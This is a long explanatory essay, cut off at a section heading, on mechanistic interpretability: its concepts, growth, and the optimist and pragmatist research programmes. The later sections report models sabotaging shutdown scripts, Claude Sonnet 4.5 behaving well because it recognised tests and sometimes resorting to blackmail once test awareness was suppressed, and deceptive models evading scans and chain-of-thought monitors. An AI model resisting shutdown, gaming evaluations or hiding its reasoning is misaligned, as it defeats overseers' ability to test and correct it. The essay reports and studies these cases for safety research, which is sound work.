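# The state of interpretability research: its progress, its false starts, and why insiders and outsiders judge it differently

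## What interpretability research is and how the field grew

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, work internally. It aims to explain a network's behaviour by finding out what the network has learned and how it computes. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for these explanations in the network's internal parts and how they causally affect one another. Since about 2021 it has focused mostly on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many of its researchers want to make AI safer. If people could understand a model's internal workings, they might catch a deception or a dangerous skill that doesn't show in its answers. Other researchers mainly want to know how such complicated systems work. The field has grown quickly since 2020, and people who follow it closely disagree about how much it has achieved.

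### Why visible numbers do not explain a network

A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets its parameters, which can number in the billions, and the network combines them with a user's prompt step by step to produce an output. Anyone who has the model's files can print every parameter and every intermediate result, so calling the network a black box is slightly misleading. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025 that researchers know exactly what happens mathematically but don't know what it means.

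In ordinary software, a programmer chooses the steps and names the variables, but nobody does this for a neural network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs, and does not reward arrangements that people can follow.

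Sharkey and colleagues mention a simple example of this. Researchers trained a tiny network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 plus 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve where needed. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves. Although the network added correctly and researchers could see every parameter, they understood its method only in retrospect.

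Access to all the numbers is still a great advantage. Researchers can easily change one neuron in a network and rerun it under otherwise identical conditions, which a neuroscientist cannot do with a human brain. Much of the field's method depends on such experiments.

### The basic concepts in one example

In the same interview, Nanda uses the question "What sport does Michael Jordan play?" A language model that answers "basketball" first splits the text into words or pieces of words and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one word to another, for instance from "Michael" to "Jordan". MLP layers, which sit between the attention layers, work on each word's list separately. At the end, the model gives a score to every word it could write next, and "basketball" scores highest.

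An *activation* is any number, or list of numbers, that the model computes on the way to its output. A *neuron* is a single hidden unit, which in a language model is usually part of an MLP layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A neuron's activation on the word "Jordan" might be 3.2, but the model contains no label for what that number represents.

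A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, such as "this person plays basketball". Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in activation space. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, its activations are a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along the basketball direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the Jordan question, it might consist of the attention that joins the two names, the neurons that supply the sport, and the later attention that carries the sport to the end of the sentence, where the model gives its answer.

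The tidiest arrangement would be one neuron for each feature, and real networks often lack it. A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several things that seem unrelated, say basketball, Korean text and legal citations. One proposed reason is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Two neurons are enough to show how that could work. Let them hold three features as three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart:

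- basketball = (1, 0)
- baseball = (−0.5, 0.87)
- tennis = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching number in that feature's arrow. When only basketball is present, the reading is 1 for basketball and −0.5 for each of the others, so a rule that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. When basketball and baseball are both present, each reads only 0.5. When all three are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Overlap therefore works as long as features seldom occur together, but it leaves neither neuron with a single meaning. The second neuron, for example, is positive for baseball and negative for tennis.

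A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. This would undo the overlap if the dictionary matched the features the model actually uses.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one for sports, a researcher runs the model on the names of many athletes, records the activations at one layer, labels each by sport and trains the classifier on most of them. If the probe correctly identifies the sport of the remaining athletes, the information is present at that layer, though the model may not use it.

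*Activation patching* tests for use. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, set it out as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the Jordan question and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "What sport does Babe Ruth play?" and answers "baseball".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Babe Ruth question again, but the researcher overwrites one chosen activation with its value from the Jordan run.

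Suppose the score for "basketball" minus the score for "baseball" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The patch has restored 6 of the 8 points lost to the corruption, or 75%, so the patched part accounts for much of the model's choice of sport. If the difference stays at −4 after a patch, the patched part probably does not matter by itself.

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. A researcher might add a multiple of the basketball direction while the model reads about Babe Ruth, and see whether it now answers "basketball". If it does, the direction influences the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that showing such an influence is a much weaker result than finding the mechanism behind a behaviour, although papers labelled mechanistic interpretability report both.

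Researchers use these tools in two ways. In reverse engineering, they divide the network into parts and try to work out what each part does. Sparse autoencoders are used mainly for this. In concept-based work, they start from a concept such as "basketball" and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it, usually with probes. Two standards apply to both approaches. The first is *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the model performs. The second is whether a new method beats a *baseline*, a simpler method used for comparison. For example, an analysis of a model's activations adds little if simply asking the model a question reveals as much.

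### From distributed representations to the split of 2025

Researchers were asking the questions of interpretability before the field had that name. Barez and colleagues trace these questions to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and others described distributed representations, in which many units together represent one concept. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Interest returned in the 2010s, once deep networks had become useful. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures of what the parts of an image classifier respond to, and between 2016 and 2019 researchers on language processing accumulated many probing results. Other interpretability researchers in those years worked on explaining single decisions by the parts of the input that mattered most, or built models simple enough to understand without explanation.

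Mechanistic interpretability took its present shape from Circuits, a research programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020 after several years of work on visualising features. They described neural networks as features connected by algorithms that people can understand, and in their early work they studied an image classifier. In 2021 and 2022 researchers moved to language models, first toy versions and then GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Sparse autoencoders were the leading tool from 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters.

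In 2025, interpretability researchers divided over strategy. Nanda and colleagues argued for pragmatic interpretability, which prioritizes immediate uses such as monitoring and steering over complete understanding. Leo Gao instead favored ambitious interpretability, which seeks a full causal account of what a model computes, even if this takes great effort.

An older division also separates mechanistic researchers from academic researchers in language processing. Much early mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount that when the two groups met, many language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering methods that others had already refined. Probing is hard to place because it is older than mechanistic interpretability, but people now often count it as part of that field.

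### How large the field is

Wiblin introduces the 2025 interview by saying the field had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds. In the interview, Nanda estimates a couple of hundred people. Both are rough estimates by people close to the field, and counts of papers are more exact. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorts about 80,000 papers from five leading AI conferences by topic. The last column shows shares calculated from its counts.

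| Year | Papers on mechanistic interpretability | All papers at the five conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% |

The topic has grown faster than the conferences themselves, but in 2025 it still accounted for only one paper in 200. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, though they are extrapolating from a short period of rapid growth.

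Counts of this kind miss a good deal of work because many researchers who study model internals do not use the term. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The database also leaves out the blogs and forums where much of the work appears. For 2024, it listed 1,963 publications under "explainable artificial intelligence", the much broader effort to justify the outputs of AI systems.

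The field has had its own workshops at two major conferences, ICML in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. The second drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026. They designed the programme for the third workshop around the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

The field has also attracted investors. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million within a year of its founding from investors including the AI developer Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (*Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). In November 2026 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company (*OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition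 of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were struggling to understand how OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches. These sums depend on what investors and buyers expect of the methods, so they are poor evidence of how well the methods work.

### Insiders, outsiders and four views

Insiders are people who do interpretability research. Outsiders are the AI researchers in other areas, executives, investors, journalists and policymakers who also judge it. Outsiders vary in how well they know the research. A machine-learning professor may have read the papers and think little of them, while a policymaker may have read only headlines.

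Some people are hard to class as insiders or outsiders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for the field in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In a passage picked out by the blogger Manton Reece (2025), Amodei writes as an insider, describing the surprise of "people outside the field" and using "we" for both Anthropic and the field at large. But his job is to run a company, which employs interpretability researchers and has invested in Goodfire. He is best classed as an outsider with unusually good access and a stake in the outcome.

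Researchers at start-ups raise the opposite difficulty, because they are insiders by any definition, but their employers' value depends on other people's confidence in the methods. They also move between companies. In *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, The Information reported that during the talks with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher.

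Opinions on the field's progress fall into four broad groups. Optimists believe researchers can now read much of what models compute. Pragmatists such as Nanda think partial tools are worth more than complete explanations. Gao and others reply that complete explanations are still the right aim. Sceptics think the whole effort is misdirected.

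## The optimists' case: researchers can now read much of what models compute

Optimists hold that neural networks can be read, though with difficulty, and that researchers have already read enough of them to expect to read much more. Amodei makes this case in his April 2025 essay, where he wrote that recent results had made him feel that "we are on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way".

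### A brain scan for AI

Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody can see why a model does what it does. His main example is that training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Questioning the model would be no more reliable than asking people whether they are terrorists. As long as nobody can catch a model doing either, he writes, the evidence for this danger is mostly theoretical arguments, which some people find convincing and others laughable. Another example is misuse. Developers try to stop models from helping with biological weapons, but there are a huge number of ways to trick a model, and developers discover each one only by trying it. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model had, they might be able to block the tricks systematically. Opacity also keeps AI out of some ordinary work, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires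 lenders to explain their decisions.

His remedy is a scan for AI models, like a medical MRI. A developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, retrain it to correct any it finds, and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a drug is working. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

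Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the full scan might come years after the systems he most wanted to scan. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wanted more researchers to join the field, and he wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead, so that they could use some of the extra time for interpretability. He did not want governments to require companies to scan their models yet, because the methods were too undeveloped to know what such a law should require.

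Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives a more basic reason for confidence, which is that researchers can see every parameter and activation, so whatever the model is doing must be there to find. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things without such access. Goodfire also points to structure that researchers have already found in models. Its staff recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Other researchers found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by rotation.

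Full access to a model means that no information is missing, but people may still be unable to turn that information into an explanation. Researchers understood even the tiny modular-addition network only in retrospect, and a frontier model is vastly larger. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can ultimately explain. The optimists' case therefore rests mainly on what researchers have read so far.

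### From a copying rule to millions of features

One of the first mechanisms Anthropic's researchers found in language models copies from earlier text. If a story mentions Priya Raman and later repeats "Priya", the next word is probably "Raman". The researchers worked out how models with only two attention layers and no MLP layers make this prediction. A component in the first layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it. A component in the second layer, now called an induction head, searches the earlier text for a word whose record is "Priya", finds "Raman", and raises its score as the next word.

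People could follow this mechanism from beginning to end, and it seemed to matter well beyond toy models. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers reported that induction heads form at the stage of training when models abruptly get better at using earlier text. They suggested that these heads might account for most of that ability in models of any size. But they said that their causal evidence was strong only for small models without MLP layers, and that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

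The MLP neurons were much harder to interpret. Amodei recalls that the vast majority were polysemantic, which he attributes to superposition. This problem held up progress until researchers tried sparse autoencoders. In October 2023 Anthropic published a large set of interpretable features from a language model with a single layer. Its researchers then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and found more than 30 million features. That was too many for people to read through, so they used an AI system to examine and describe each one.

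To show that a feature could affect the model, Anthropic's researchers artificially amplified the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and Claude then mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Like any steering result, this showed only that the feature influences the output. It did not test whether sparse autoencoders work better than simpler methods. Amodei also acknowledges that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features found would be at most 3% of the total. He questions what use a complete list would be, since there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

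### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for following the steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), developed it on an 18-layer model, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorized a similar sentence. They investigated as follows:

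1. They trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the MLP layers. It imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt they added correction terms to cover the difference. Nobody can interpret these terms, but their size indicates how much the explanation leaves out.
2. They ran the Dallas prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature pushed on the others and on the answer. The result is a network of causal links, which they call an attribution graph. They then removed the weak links.
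3. They grouped related features by hand and gave the groups labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
4. They read off the main paths. "Dallas" activates "Texas", "capital" activates "say a capital", and together these lead to "say Austin".
5. They tested the paths in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

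The last step matters most because a graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude. Here the hypothesis correctly predicted Claude's behavior. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude reasons in two steps on this prompt, although they found that it also uses a shortcut at the same time.

The same method also produced less expected evidence that Claude can pick a rhyme in advance, even though it writes one word at a time. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Suppressing those features, or adding others, strongly changed the probability of the final word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model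 had not planned or their tool had missed the planning.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these results are selective. The method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they write, the explanations capture a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they do not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Anthropic's researchers later found a way to trace attention as well, but many questions about it remain open. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, which seems right. The Dallas case establishes that Claude 3.5 Haiku can carry out a hidden intermediate step, but because the examples were hand-picked, they don't show how often it does.

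This kind of work persuaded some outsiders. In January 2026, MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The magazine chooses technologies it expects to have the greatest impact on the world, so the listing is a forecast by well-informed journalists, not a test of the methods.

### Reading words the model does not write

The strongest evidence for the optimists so far appeared in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read activations that takes less compute than earlier methods. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, translates activations in the middle of the model into a ranked list of words. The researchers worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

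It works by measuring small effects. If a researcher nudges an activation at some layer, the nudge passes through the remaining layers and slightly raises or lowers the score of each word that the model could write, now or later in the text. On a single prompt these effects depend heavily on the context, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts. In symbols, they calculated for each layer ℓ

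J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the word at position t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer for the same word or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into word scores. The words at the top are those that the activation tends to make the model write, on average across many contexts.

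Many of these words appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the model's middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else the same, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate fact, the answer changed to match the swap 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

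Swapping "spider", the intermediate fact, took effect earlier in the network than swapping "8", the answer. This suggests that the model uses the fact before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "8", so that swapping it changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also argue that these word-like directions form a kind of shared workspace, which many parts of the model write to and read from. About 25 of them are active at a time, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout the middle layers, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. In another experiment,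 they replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

The idea of a workspace comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, though Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything. Information sharing through the workspace is also less reliable than the best examples suggest. Swapping "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials (40%) with countries, months, animals and numbers, and doubling their strength raised the rate to 53%. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), features the France example but omits the overall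 success rate.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, who wrote one of the replies, was persuaded that models keep a working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. He and two junior researchers had also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They reproduced some of the findings, including the results across languages, but not the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda thinks their own mistakes or the weaker model could explain the failures. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. He suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model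 represents similarly. The basic idea therefore has outside support, but some of the most striking results have so far been shown only in Claude.

### Where the 2027 target stands

The lens can reveal a judgement that a model keeps out of its answer, which makes it directly relevant to the problem that worries Amodei most. Anthropic describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did after researchers suppressed the directions for such words, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognizing a test. Nanda is more cautious, because suppressing a direction may also just stop the model from writing words like "fake", and what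 a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects that some of the effect is real.

Exposing a hidden judgement in one case does not show that the lens can reliably find most problems. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that monitoring with it would be sufficient. The lens detects only concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single word or word fragment, and some of its readouts make no sense to them. Their experiments show that well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace, as the fluent Spanish did. A harmful habit might do the same if training had reinforced it often enough. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and raise many false alarms, and adds that "basically no existing interpretability technique" reliably flags everything important.

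His standard is stricter than Anthropic's, which requires catching most problems, not all. Even so, these judgements from mid-2026 make it hard to argue that the field had reached Anthropic's target by then, or was close. It will also be hard to say whether Anthropic meets the target, because "by 2027" could mean the start or end of the year, and Amodei did not specify which problems count or how often a method must catch them to be reliable.

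## The pragmatists' case: partial tools are worth more than complete explanations

Pragmatists like Nanda hold that researchers can make AI safer with tools that reveal only part of what a model is doing. Nanda does not expect interpretability to catch everything that matters in a model, and he no longer thinks it has to. He once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, and his team at Google DeepMind worked towards that goal before changing course in 2025.

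### From a long shot to a safer bet

Nanda explained his change of mind in the Wiblin interview, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. When he entered the field around 2020, people told him that neural networks were inscrutable, which he found depressing. Then he saw Olah's work on image models, in which some neurons responded to curves and others to anything connected with Donald Trump. Nanda later worked out the Fourier method used by the modular-addition network by studying its parameters. He began to think researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. He thought success would be valuable enough to justify trying, despite a good chance of failure.

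He still thinks it was right to try. But models proved very messy, and he now sees no realistic way to understand them well enough to give firm guarantees. Meanwhile, partial tools had started to be useful. He says he went from seeing a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to "a high chance this is a medium big deal". Two such bets can be worth the same on average, as with a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit of 10. But the second bet favours tools that work soon, even if they explain little.

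His team's experience with sparse autoencoders pushed Nanda the same way. In early 2024 the researchers spent six months trying to make the autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately while using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a smaller error meant for understanding the model. In a short talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in that time. The team learned more once it used the autoencoders for practical tasks, and simpler methods did better on several of them.

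### Why a clean scan would not prove a model honest

In May 2025, soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He used to accept the opposing argument, that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal computations. He now thinks people who make this argument focus on the flaws of behavioural tests and overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability.

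The tools miss things. Sparse autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly, and researchers can misread the features they find. Researchers also have no known correct explanation to compare with, so they cannot measure how much a tool has missed. This makes it very hard to prove that something is absent. If researchers understood 99% of a model and found no deception there, the remaining 1% could still contain it. Nanda suspects that models combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part, but he is not sure. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

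Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is deceptive, and that a scan catches 90% of deceptive models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being deceptive. If the scan catches only half, the chance is about 5%. Either result is a useful improvement on 10%, but nobody can tell which one applies without independently knowing which models are deceptive. Nanda is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive, because researchers can check a positive finding by other means.

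He said he was not very confident in this forecast. A new approach to interpretability could prove him wrong, and so could AI systems that do thousands of years' worth of research, which he said he could not reason about well. He is just as pessimistic about other ways of ensuring that an AI far more intelligent than people is safe.

His alternative is to combine imperfect safeguards, such as probes, behavioural tests and a second AI model that reads the first one's reasoning. These help most when they miss different problems. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems together miss only 4% if their failures are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones. A probe can therefore be worth adding even if it is less accurate than the test it supplements.

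### Choosing a problem and measuring progress

In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues set out a way of working based on this outlook in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their main aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI here means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. They want their research to be useful within about ten years, and they especially value work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years.

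They start with a problem, which they call a North Star, whose solution would clearly serve that aim. Because the models that worry them most do not exist yet, they then choose a *proxy task*, which has an objective result on today's models and indicates progress towards the North Star. Success at the proxy task should convince a researcher that the real problem has become easier. A badly chosen proxy can be very misleading. For example, a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a careless test and still miss strategic deception.

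Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, applied this approach to cases where training data contain misleading cues that developers cannot realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Their ultimate goal was to control what a model learns from such data. Their proxy task was to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they settled on removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

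Nanda's team also asks whether interpretability researchers have a *comparative advantage* in a problem, meaning that they can add more there than elsewhere. The team thinks these researchers are especially good at manipulating activations and investigating why a model did something strange. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's usual tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. More realistic tests would have been hard to write, partly because the model could recognise AI-written text. Anthropic's interpretability researchers instead subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction might itself have caused some of that behaviour, but Nanda's team doubts this.

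The same example illustrates *method minimalism*, the rule that researchers should try the simplest method first and move to a harder one only if it fails. The steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of prompts, one about being in a test and the other about talking to a real user. Nanda's team had expected sparse autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier, but the autoencoders did not outperform the prompt pair.

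### A model that resisted shutdown

In one of the team's investigations, the simplest method was enough. The research group Palisade had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown script to finish a task. The behavior looked like a possible survival drive, and Nanda was concerned when he first saw it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* recreated the situation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one at a time with a command, solve them, and submit its answers at the end. When it made its third request, a message warned that the next request would shut it down. To comply with the shutdown, Gemini had to make that request anyway, before it had submitted any answers.

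The researchers first read Gemini's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. When Gemini did not comply with a user's instruction to allow a shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least save its progress. It often also suggested that the shutdown might be a puzzle it was supposed to solve. The researchers suspected that the instructions conflicted, so they changed them and ran each version 1,000 times.

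| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except an immediate request as a failure to comply, so the first row does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. Gemini often just tried to submit its answers early or save them. But in the second version, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the permission to run it. The clearer instructions also led two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to comply fully.

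A strong survival drive should have shown up when Gemini was threatened with being wiped, but compliance stayed at 100%. The team therefore concluded, without using any internal tools, that ambiguous instructions were to blame. The test did not rule out a weak preference for survival. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and Gemini's reasoning showed signs that it recognised the situation as a simulation.

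Whether the remedy works also depends on the wording and the model. Palisade's own clearer prompts did not fully stop the resistance, which DeepMind's team confirmed when it tried them. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with DeepMind's wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also reports that behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was. Surprisingly, the models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

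One critic argued that the team's explanation was no reason to worry less. Safety researchers have long feared that an AI will resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, whatever the task is. Developers cannot write an exception for every such harmful shortcut. One of the study's researchers replied that Gemini had responded to an obstacle in one task, which is poor evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. That seems a fair reading of the experiment, but the critic's worry still stands, because the team identified which instructions caused the behaviour without explaining why training had produced a model that sometimes puts its task ahead of a request to allow shutdown.

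### Whether performance crowds out understanding

The main objection to the pragmatic programme is that it rewards performance over understanding. Working with a model's internals takes extra effort, and if projects must also compete with black-box baselines, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, the ones that perform well will survive whether or not they teach anyone how models work. Subtracting a direction can improve a test result without explaining the model, and a real discovery may have no immediate use. Another critic, replying to the team's post, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories, or would have achieved as much if they had considered only plans that would be useful within ten years.

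Google DeepMind's team replies that researchers can also test understanding. A proxy task can be a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. The team also accepts research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers stop after a set time, ideally two weeks, and look for such a test.

It gives an example from Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom it also supervised. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from and found that the two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences. Many of these sentences began with "Wait" and went back over an earlier step. The base model could backtrack fairly well if the researchers supplied the "Wait", so perhaps it already had the skill but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they generated the text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination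 recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

This answers part of the objection, because a project like this needs to make a correct, non-obvious prediction but doesn't have to outperform a baseline. But the team expects new methods to beat simpler ones, and it wants to judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks too. A method that took ten years to beat prompting would look like a failure for most of that time. The team accepts that some researchers should take such risks, though its members disagree about how many. It expects too many to choose basic science anyway, because they find it appealing.

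The team's main example also partly supports the critics. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use. Lindsey values objective tasks as a final check but is wary of focusing on them during research. Nanda's team attributes his success with this looser approach to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

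### What has happened since

The DeepMind team has since published several short studies in the same spirit. It found that very simple AI agents can reliably detect interesting differences in behaviour between models. It also found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Nanda remains open to new internal tools and supported the Jacobian lens, but he is sceptical of some optimistic claims. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he disputed Cammarata's claim in October 2026 that most neurons are readable.

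Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards the pragmatists. It had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by dividing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science.

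One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's chain of thought, the pragmatists' favourite simple method, may reveal less as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepMind's team could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because Gemini had written down its reasons. If a future model resists shutdown without writing down its reasons, researchers may need tools for examining its internals, which DeepMind's team did not use.

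## The case for still aiming at complete explanations

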